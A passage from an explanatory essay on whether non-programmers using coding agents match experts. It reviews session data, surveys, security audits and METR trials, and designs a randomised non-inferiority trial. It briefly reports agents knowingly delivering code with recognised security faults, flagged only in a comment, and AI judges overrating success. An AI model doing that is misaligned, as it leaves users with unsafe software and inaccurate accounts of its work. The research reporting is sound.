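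The gap between occupations stayed at five percentage points over the seven months, while both groups' success rates rose. Both groups had the tool, so better models seem to have helped them about equally. Managers had a slightly higher success rate than software workers. Anthropic suggests that managers may be good at delegating, or may just be more likely to say when they are satisfied, which counts as evidence of success.

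### Two readings of the same results

An optimist can cite the five-point gap as evidence that a coding background matters little once an agent writes the code, while a sceptic can cite the fact that novices reached verified success only about half as often as everyone else as evidence that expertise still matters. Both readings fit the data because the expertise rating measures command of the particular task, not training as a programmer.

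Anthropic illustrates this with an accountant who has never used Python. If she tells Claude exactly which rules an account-reconciliation script must enforce, and notices the case it gets wrong at the end of the month, she counts as an expert at that task. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. By this standard, the accountant with the duplicate payments is an expert when she explains how to treat reversed payments, and probably a novice an hour later when she asks the agent to put her program on the web. The results are therefore more encouraging for the personal tool in the first forecasting question than for the online shop in the third.

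The company goes further and concludes that success depends on how well people understand their problem, "not whether they're trained in coding." That is too strong, because in many sessions the problem is about software. In the company's example of an expert's request, the user shows deep knowledge of the code and the technical environment. Someone who wants an agent to speed up a slow database needs coding expertise to count as an expert at that task. The rating mixes coding expertise with domain expertise, so it can't show how much each contributed to success.

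### Self-chosen tasks and a shared transcript

Users also chose their own tasks, which can hide a real difference in skill. Suppose software workers succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, while accountants succeed at 50% and 10%. If half of the software workers' tasks are hard but only a fifth of the accountants' are, accountants succeed 42% of the time overall and software workers 40%, even though accountants do ten points worse on both easy and hard tasks. A related problem, noted in METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), is that people with AI take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building nice-to-have tools.

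To reduce this problem, Anthropic's researchers compared novices with experts only within sessions that involved the same kind of work, subject, month and estimated value. They also separated software workers from everyone else, so the effect of expertise isn't just a difference between those two groups. But they estimated value from the price of similar freelance jobs, and they call those estimates coarse. Two scripts that would each cost $200 can still differ a lot in difficulty. The occupation figures are unadjusted shares of sessions, so differences in the tasks people chose could distort the five-point gap even more.

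Rating expertise and success from the same transcript can also produce a correlation between them even if expertise makes no difference. A precise request makes the user look like an expert, and it also gives the model a clear standard for declaring success. If the agent misunderstands a request and the session goes badly, the user may look confused and get a lower expertise rating. Testing users' expertise before they start would avoid this.

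Occupation is also a poor measure of coding skill. A biologist who has written scripts for ten years counts as working outside software, and accountants who choose to use a coding agent probably know more about computers than most accountants. The 29% success rate for other occupations may therefore be too high for non-experts as defined here.

The rules for verification could bias the comparison in either direction. People who don't keep a project history or run tests have fewer ways to produce evidence of success, which would make non-programmers look less successful than they are. But a user's confirmation can count even when the user is wrong, so a session could be a verified success if the accountant approved a web page that exposed her clients' statements. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see whether anyone later used the code.

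Some failures may also be missing from the records. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers agreed to share. An AI judge gave these sessions an average success rating of 73 out of 100. If 30% of all sessions had failed completely and left no record, the true average would be 51.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it benefits commercially from the conclusion that people in any job can use it. It did publish the unflattering result for novices and the wording of its questions to the model, but the transcripts are private, so outsiders can't check the ratings against them. The sessions also predate Claude Fable 5 and this autumn's models.

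### What people do when the code breaks

The session study shows that novices give up more often but provides little evidence of why. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders about this in February for *From Prompting to Verification*. They recruited 54 non-developers (who reported no programming training or professional experience), 54 novices (who had done courses or small projects) and 54 professionals.

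All three groups considered AI-written code useful for prototypes but often flawed. They also gave similar answers about how often they ran code without checking it first and how far they trusted code they didn't fully understand.

The groups differed more in how they dealt with errors. The median non-developer agreed that they sometimes gave up on debugging because they couldn't understand the AI's code, while the median novice was neutral and the median professional disagreed. Non-developers were also more likely than professionals to prompt the tool again instead of looking for the fault themselves. About 45% of professionals said they always checked the code before using it, and the only respondents who said they never checked were non-developers.

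In one of the 18 public accounts of building software with AI in Sato's *Repair as Representational Work* (2026), a woman with no programming experience rebuilt her app three times because she couldn't read the code well enough to see what had broken. In another, a reviewer gave the user two suggestions. The user carried out the one that was easy to restate as an instruction to the tool and abandoned the one that required a judgement first. An agent's security warning could fail in the same way if the accountant doesn't know what to do about it.

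The survey relies on self-reports, and professionals may exaggerate how carefully they check. The groups also overlap. More than half of the non-developers said they did some coding without AI. Of the 96 people whose answers could be matched to a screening four weeks earlier, 25 had changed their answer about their experience. Three-quarters of participants used ChatGPT and only 6% of non-developers used Claude. Many participants may therefore have been pasting code from a chatbot rather than directing a coding agent.

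Fawzy and colleagues found that the differences between groups disappeared once they adjusted for how much people vibe coded, how long they had been doing it, and how much they coded without AI. Regular coding without AI is a large part of what separates a professional from a non-developer, so adjusting for it removes much of the difference the survey was meant to measure. People who coded more without AI checked AI-written code more often and were less likely to respond to an error by prompting again. The result therefore suggests that practice matters more than whether someone is labelled a professional, and it doesn't show that experience is irrelevant.

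### The work left for reviewers

Volunteers and employees on open-source projects review changes that other people propose, and their comments show some of the problems that contributors missed. *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding* (Asdaque, Haider and colleagues, 2026) examines 22,953 AI-assisted proposals from 1,719 people. The researchers ranked these people by how often they had saved code changes on GitHub since opening their account, and called the lower half less experienced.

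Proposals from the less experienced half changed about 1.5 times as many files as those from the more experienced half and received 4.5 times as many review comments. They took about five times as long to resolve, and their acceptance rate was 31% lower. But the absolute burden was sometimes small. Routine maintenance proposals from the less experienced half averaged 0.86 comments, compared with 0.13 for the more experienced half.

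To find out what went wrong, Asdaque and colleagues read the 15 most heavily reviewed new features from the less experienced half. The AI had often written plausible code that didn't fit the project. In one case, the code ran into time limits on the project's test servers. In another, the developer had trouble making a feedback feature comply with the project's privacy rules. Both problems involve design as well as coding.

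The less experienced half could easily have included experts, such as senior engineers whose employers keep their code private. The most active people may also have been proposing changes to projects they helped to run, where colleagues would approve them quickly. Experienced contributors already had more proposals accepted before AI coding tools became common. The study suggests that some gap remained among people who all used AI, but it doesn't show how much of the gap the tools had closed.

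### Security faults in released apps

The accountant has no reviewer to catch her mistakes before clients use her program. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, looked for faults in apps already open to the public. They searched GitHub for apps in which AI had written at least 90% of the code, found 984 live web apps, and picked 200 at random. Four AI auditors examined each app, and another agent tested the suspected faults. A fault counted only if two researchers then agreed that an attacker could exploit it.

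They confirmed 1,186 faults and found at least one in 91% of the apps. The median faulty app had six, and about two-thirds of the faults were of high or critical severity. In one app, the agent had left a note to add a password check later but never added one, so anyone who entered a registered email address could log in. A healthcare provider's site exposed a large amount of customer information.

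More than half of the faults broke a security rule that the user's request had not mentioned, such as the requirement to check on the server whether a visitor may see a record. But Deng and colleagues didn't record who had built the apps, and many Claude Code users are professionals. The study also had no comparison group of apps that professionals had written by hand.

Baumann and colleagues compared ways of working rather than experts and non-experts. They ran an automatic scanner on code before and after each change. Vibe-coded changes introduced 0.47 security faults per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when a developer and an agent wrote the code together and 0.12 when the developer wrote all of it. Developers may vibe code their less important projects, so the way of working may not account for the whole difference.

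The share of apps with at least one fault, 91%, is less informative than the number and seriousness of the faults, because some hand-written apps would clearly have faults too. The median app in the larger collection from which the 200 came had about 8,250 lines. At the rate for human-written code, an app of that length would have one fault on average. If faults occurred independently, about 63% of such apps would have at least one, compared with 98% at the vibe-coding rate. The scanner and the audit count faults differently, so these figures are only a rough guide.

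Deng and colleagues also tested how easily a user could prevent such faults. For each of 70 faults, they restored the program to its state before the fault appeared and asked an agent for the same feature again, three times under each of eight set-ups. With a short prompt of the kind a non-expert might write, the fault came back in 26% of runs. Asking for code that was "ready for production" cut this to 11%, and giving the agent security instructions cut it to 12%. The accountant could do either without learning to program, provided she knew that it helped.

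A more detailed prompt with technical instructions raised the rate to 46%, apparently because the agent followed the instructions too literally. The researchers deliberately left the relevant security rule out of every prompt, and a real expert might have included it, so this doesn't show that experts get worse results. A stronger model than the standard one made no difference, although a weaker one did worse. Similarly, *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), a study of 159 developers, found no significant security benefit from the paid version of Google's Gemini over the free one.

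In 90 of the 434 runs in which a fault came back, the agent recognised the danger and delivered the faulty code anyway, often with a warning or a comment in the code instead of a repair. The accountant might never see a comment in code she doesn't read. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while developers corrected, rejected or interrupted its work in about half. A non-expert may not know when to intervene. In an earlier experiment by Perry and colleagues, cited in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure.

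### Finished work compared with a professional's

The Remote Labor Index measures whether a client would accept an AI agent's finished work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). It consists of 240 real freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The main score is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

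The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Better set-ups explain part of the rise. For the July results, the agents had over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent to criticise their drafts.

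The index also provides evidence about the reliability of AI judges. The center built one and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators on older AI models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while humans accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while humans accepted 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D model.

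If Claude similarly overrated success in the session study, the success rates for both software workers and others are too high. The order of the groups may be more reliable, since the center's judge still ranked the AI models well. But those models all attempted the same projects, whereas Claude Code users chose their own.

The agent works alone, so the 41.3% does not estimate what a non-expert would get by using it. A person could improve the result by answering questions or noticing a mistake, or could make it worse, as novices sometimes did in the biology tests described earlier. The index covers architecture, video, audio and 3D design as well as web apps, so its overall score is not a success rate for software. A professional had completed every project from the client's brief, so the index excludes requests too vague to work from. It also does not test whether the agent can maintain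 its work over the following year.

Despite these differences, many of the clients were probably like the accountant in buying work from a field they didn't know. If she gave an agent a clear brief and accepted whatever it delivered, her results might resemble the agent's own results on the index. At a rate of 41.3%, however, more than half of the work she accepted would fall short of a professional's, and she would need to recognise which work that was.

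## Designing a trial that could settle the prediction

Claude Code's users choose their own projects, so their records can't show how an accountant and an engineer would each have done on the same one. In a randomised trial, the organisers choose the project and assign the tool at random. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026) mentions a precedent by Zare and Assal, who compared the security of code written by novice and experienced developers, with and without GitHub's Copilot. They found that Copilot generally made no difference for either group. But the novices were already developers, and security is only part of what an expert contributes.

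### Four groups

The organisers recruit programmers with at least five years' professional experience and people who know another field, such as accounting, but have never programmed. They randomly assign half of each group to work with a coding agent and the other half to work without one.

The prediction is about the aided accountants. Comparing them with the aided programmers shows how much training is still worth when everyone has the tool, which is what the student and the employer in the section on resolution criteria wanted to know. The unaided programmers represent the professional the small charity could never afford. The trial also needs the unaided accountants, even though everyone expects them to do badly, because without their results nobody could tell how much of the aided accountants' success was due to the tool.

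The trial can assign the tool by lottery, but not five years of programming experience. Programmers may also differ from accountants in other ways, such as being younger or more patient with computers. The trial can therefore show that the tool caused a gain within each group, but not that training caused the gap between the groups. This matters to the student, who wants to know what training would do for her, but less for the prediction, which is only about whether a gap remains.

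Each person should work either with the agent throughout or without it throughout, because using AI can change how people work afterwards. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes of AI help, people who lost it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. A trial in which everyone did some tasks with the agent and some without would need fewer people, because each person would serve as their own comparison. But an accountant who lost her agent halfway through would probably do worse than one who never had it, and the organisers would overestimate what the tool adds.

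The people running the trial also have to keep the unaided groups from using AI. Guntuku (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched weekly ChatGPT users' chat histories to their records as paid participants in online studies. Of these users, 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once. Only 1% of their submissions involved it, but most of the studies took much less work than building a shop, and researchers almost always paid for the assisted answers, even when they had banned AI.

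*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* offers a good model for such a trial. Its novices worked in a laboratory on computers supplied by the researchers, who blocked AI tools for the unaided group on both the computers and the network. They also blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask a friend. In the exit survey, only four of the 76 people in the unaided group reported using AI, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group, so the groups differed in access to the tool and not in preparation.

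### Projects, hidden tests and blind judges

Participants should get a brief like one from a real client. For the online shop in the third graded question, it might describe the goods, prices and delivery area, and ask for card payment. It would not mention checking prices on the server or protecting customers' records. Participants in the biology trial likewise got a goal but no procedure, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

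To keep the criteria hidden, one team writes the brief and another writes the checks and the list of attacks. The second team has no contact with participants and publishes nothing until everyone has finished, because an agent with internet access could otherwise find the list. An actor plays the client and never brings up refunds, but gives the same scripted answer to any participant or agent who asks about them. The trial therefore measures asking the right question as part of the skill, whether the person or the agent thought of it.

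The organisers register the brief, the scoring rules and the planned analysis before they recruit anyone. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) make transparency one of the five principles behind their 33 guidelines for trials of this kind. Collecting forecasts at this stage also helps. For the biology trial, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares earlier predictions with the outcome. If an optimist and a sceptic have each written down the four success rates they expect, neither can later claim to have expected a result they didn't forecast.

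Reviewers then judge the software without knowing who made it. In the biology trial, two couriers collected samples labelled with code names and mixed the two groups' samples before the assessors saw them. With software, an assistant would install each program on a clean computer and remove names, the history of changes and any comment that mentions an AI tool. Reviewers might still recognise an agent's style, but that would reveal little about the maker's group in the most important comparison, because agents will have written most of the code for both the aided accountants and the aided programmers. The organisers can also ask reviewers to guess each maker's group, and report how often the guesses were right.

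Human judgement matters here because automated tests pass too much work that reviewers would reject. METR (2026) had the maintainers of open-source projects review code that AI agents had written to fix known problems, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written it. The Decoder reports that four maintainers looked at 296 contributions and would have rejected about half of those that passed the automated tests. METR also had them review human-written fixes for the same problems, to allow for reviewers who are strict or inconsistent whoever wrote the code. A trial of non-experts could do the same by including a few programs that professionals had already delivered to satisfied clients, without telling reviewers which ones they were.

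Security testers attack a running copy of each program, and the organisers count serious flaws separately from the overall score.

### A change six months later

Six months after delivery, every participant gets the same change requests, such as accepting a second currency or handling a bank's new file format. Participants who had the agent can still use it. The organisers tell everyone at the start that changes will come, as a real client would, but not what the changes will be.

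A trial that ended when the software was delivered would probably make the tool look better than it is. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short program themselves and produce another with a chatbot. The researchers then planted faults in both. On average, participants found 11% more of the faults in the code they had written themselves, and finished 20% faster. The programs were tiny, and the chatbot ran on a small model far behind current agents. An accountant with a good agent may never need to find a fault by reading the code, but if she does, she won't have written any of it.

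### Why finding no difference is not enough

Suppose 34% of the aided programmers and 32% of the aided accountants succeed, and the difference is not statistically significant. This would not show that non-experts now match experts. In an ordinary significance test, researchers assume that the groups are equal and reject that assumption only if chance can't plausibly explain the results. A small trial will usually fail to reject it even if the groups differ, so researchers could make the groups appear equal by recruiting very few people.

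A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the other side. The researchers first fix a margin, which is the largest shortfall they are willing to ignore. They assume that non-experts are worse by at least that much, and give up the assumption only if the data contradict it. In practice, they calculate a 95% confidence interval for the non-experts' success rate minus the experts', and the non-experts pass if:

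Lower end of the interval > −margin

The table shows three possible results, with a margin of 10 points.

| Success rates (experts, non-experts) | People per group | Difference and 95% interval | Ordinary test | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34%, 32% | 100 | −2 (−15 to +11) | No significant difference | Fail |
| 34%, 32% | 470 | −2 (−8 to +4) | No significant difference | Pass |
| 34%, 28% | 1,890 | −6 (−9 to −3) | Experts significantly better | Pass |

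With 100 people per group, non-experts could be as much as 15 points worse, so the trial does not settle the prediction. In the last row, experts are clearly better, but the difference is smaller than the one everyone had agreed to ignore.

Real trials show the same problem. In the biology trial, 5.2% of novices with AI and 6.6% of those without it completed the core tasks, and the 95% interval for the ratio of these rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues reject the hypothesis that consultants with ChatGPT performed as well as data scientists on BCG's coding task. The consultants would have failed with any margin below about 30 points.

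Careless work makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass, whereas it usually makes an effect harder to find in an ordinary trial. Suppose that among people who finish, 40% of experts and 28% of non-experts succeed, a gap of 12 points. If 30% of each group drop out and the researchers count them as failures, the rates fall to 28% and about 20%, and the gap shrinks to about 8 points. In a large enough trial, the non-experts would then pass a test with a 10-point margin because so many people dropped out. To guard against this, researchers usually analyse the results twice, once with everyone and once with only those who followed the rules, and accept a pass only if the non-experts pass both times.

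The unaided accountants' scores also help check whether the 10-point margin is suitable. If they are within 10 points of the unaided programmers' scores, the margin is useless for this task, because non-experts would pass without any tool.

### How many people, and who sets the margin

For success rates, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n per group = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ margin²

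Here *p* is the success rate the organisers expect in both groups. The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval, and the 1.28 gives non-experts a 90% chance of passing if they are as good as the experts. If *p* is 34%, the share of software workers' Claude Code sessions that ended in verified success, a 10-point margin requires about 470 people per group. Halving the margin to 5 points quadruples the number to about 1,890.

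The formula assumes that the two groups are exactly equal. If non-experts are really 5 points worse and the margin is 10, their true performance is only 5 points inside the margin, and the trial again needs about 1,800 people per group. A trial with 470 per group could easily fail to show that non-experts meet the agreed standard, even when they do.

Some groups can be smaller. If the organisers expect 34% of aided accountants to succeed but only 10% of unaided accountants, about 60 people in each group are enough to detect the difference. If they test non-inferiority only against aided programmers, the trial could therefore have two groups of 470 and two of 60, or 1,060 people. Testing non-inferiority against unaided programmers as well would require another 410 people.

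Organisers also need a pilot to check the success rates they expect. The biology researchers planned for rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which called for about 75 people per group. Both actual rates were below 7%, so the trial had little chance of detecting even a substantial benefit. It still produced useful evidence because the researchers had also recorded intermediate milestones and how many steps each person completed.

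The choice of margin is partly a value judgement, and neither side should make it alone. An AI company could choose a margin so wide that almost any result would pass, and a programmers' association could choose one so narrow that nobody could afford the trial. The people who would be harmed by a failure have the best claim to set the margin. In the duplicate-payment example, that person is the accountant. If the program misses a duplicate payment, she can check the statement by hand, so she might accept a 15-point lower chance of success to avoid hiring anyone.

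When a payment system leaks, most of the harm falls on customers, who had no say in who built it and may not find out for months. The organisers could ask a panel of shoppers, banks and insurers to set the margin before the trial. The panel might tolerate at most one extra leaking shop in every hundred, and might well choose a smaller margin.

| Project and outcome | Expected rate for experts | Margin | People per group |
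|---|---|---|---|
| Personal tool works | 80% | 15 points | 150 |
| Online shop works | 34% | 10 points | 470 |
| Online shop has a serious security flaw | 1% | 1 point | 2,080 |

The rates and margins in the table are illustrative, but they show a real difficulty, which is that trials need to be larger for software where failure matters more. For payment systems, a trial of realistic size could show that shops built by non-experts work about as often as those built by experts, but not whether they leak data twice as often.

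### METR's trials with developers

METR's attempts to measure how much AI helps experienced programmers show what can go wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

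The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while economists predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning experts 38%. Tasks instead took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. After finishing, the developers still believed AI had made them 20% faster.

The tools used in this trial are now outdated. The trial also tested only experts, on large projects they knew extremely well, where help is least useful. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with substantial gains on small new projects. The trial still matters for measurement because people who had used the tools for many hours were wrong about whether they had worked faster or slower. A trial of the prediction therefore can't rely on asking the accountants how well they did.

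*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial that METR started in August 2025. The trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

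METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because so many developers refused to work without AI. More developers than before turned down the trial, even though it paid $50 an hour for work they had chosen themselves. The lower pay probably contributed, since the first trial had paid $150. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer never completed any of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

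This had started in the first trial. One participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that tasks which seemed too important or daunting to do without AI stayed off the list. The missing tasks are likely to be those where AI helps most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a 6% speed-up overall in METR's second set of data, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. METR concludes that the true gain was probably larger than it measured, but can't say by how much.

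The four-group trial avoids part of this problem, because the organisers set the project and nobody can hold a task back. But programmers who depend heavily on agents could still refuse to take part. If they are also the best at using agents, the aided programmers in the trial will be weaker than aided programmers in general, and the accountants will match them more easily.

### A tool that changes and people who learn

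One objection to trials is that the tool will be obsolete before the results arrive. The Center for Global Development points out that a trial can take two years from planning to final measurement, by which time the AI model may no longer be available. Even during the eight-week biology trial, two new models came out, and participants switched to them if they wanted.

As with demonstrations, a failure to match programmers goes out of date as agents improve, while a match with unaided programmers should last. A match with aided programmers could also go out of date, since a better agent might help those programmers more.

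To fix this, the organisers would repeat a smaller trial every year with the same projects, keeping them unpublished so that models can't learn from them. With 100 accountants using AI tools each year, each success rate would be accurate to within about nine percentage points, enough to show a rise from 34% to 60%. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends repeating trials about every six months, and identifies the main barrier as a shortage of people who can run them well, more than cost.

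The unaided groups need not take part every year, because their results don't depend on the tool. METR (2026) lists the baseline for unaided novices as one of the biology trial's main benefits, because people had disagreed so much about it beforehand. Fixed projects eventually become too easy. Most tasks in METR's original set for measuring time horizons took people eight hours or less, and METR now has to build much longer ones (METR, 2026). The organisers can add a harder project every year or two and run it alongside the old ones, so that the results overlap.

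Another objection is that non-experts gain expertise during the trial. An accountant who spends a month building a shop with an agent and a year maintaining it has far more than the 20 hours of practice that the graded questions allow at the start. Recruiting new accountants for each yearly trial keeps one year's practice out of the next year's results. Within a trial, the organisers can give half of the later change requests to the original builders and half to newcomers who have the same agent but have never seen the program. If the newcomers do as well, the builders' success probably isn't due to practice. A short coding test without the agent, before and after the trial, would show whether people had learned to program.

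Some of this learning should count towards the result, because people who build software with agents in everyday life will also improve. The success rate after a year is therefore worth reporting alongside the rate for beginners, but as answers to different questions.

### Expensive projects and scarce unaided experts

Large projects make the trial expensive. At the $150 an hour that METR first paid, one month's work by 470 programmers would cost about $11 million, before the organisers had paid anyone else. The organisers could save money by giving every participant the same half-finished shop and asking for a week of changes, although this would leave out the initial design. They could also score each program from 0 to 100 instead of only pass or fail. If scores typically vary by 25 points around the average, a trial with a 10-point margin would need about 130 people per group instead of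 470. Doing both would cut the programmers' pay to about $800,000. However, a program that scores 70 may still be unusable, as happened with many answers in the BCG trial, so the organisers should also report the share of usable programs.

The shortage of unaided experts is harder to fix, and will probably get worse as fewer programmers remember working without AI. METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay. It also considered assigning each developer to one condition for the whole study, as in the four-group trial, but expects this would deter even more people. Organisers could instead test unaided programmers soon and reuse the results as long as the projects stay the same. They could also use work that professionals delivered to clients before AI coding tools existed, provided it was never public and the original brief survives.

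A further remedy is to give everyone AI but vary how good it is. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Nobody had to give up AI, so there was less reason to refuse to take part. The same design, used with accountants and programmers, could show whether each new model narrows the gap between them, but answering the charity's question requires knowing how large the gap would be without AI, which this design can't measure.

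### Cheaper partial tests

The full trial could also have an agent work through the same briefs alone. This would be cheap, with no extra participants to recruit or pay, and would show whether the accountants improve on what the agent does without them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Like the Remote Labor Index, such a test leaves out the user.

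Researchers can also compare companies that adopted the tools at different times, as *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) did with records from 718 firms. Coding became more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise to match, because the agents' code took longer to review and needed more revisions. A trial with individual participants would miss this extra review and revision. The study leaves out people who are not programmers, and because the firms chose when to adopt, other changes at the same time could explain some of the results.

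Surveys are even cheaper. METR (2026) asked people separately how much faster AI made their work and how much more valuable, since people can quickly finish a task that was hardly worth doing. But surveys don't measure the work itself, and the developers in METR's first trial could not tell that they had slowed down. Transcripts are better evidence of what people did. METR's *Notes* describe an attempt to estimate an upper limit on time savings using 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from its own staff. But transcripts can't show how the same people would have managed without the tool.

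The cheapest direct test of the prediction is probably a one-day trial of the duplicate-payment program with 150 aided accountants and 150 aided programmers. Paying them each $150 an hour would cost $360,000. Without unaided groups, the trial could not show how much the agent contributed to the accountants' success, and one day is too short to test maintenance. But the trial could show whether non-experts already match experts on the kind of software where even many sceptics expect them to.
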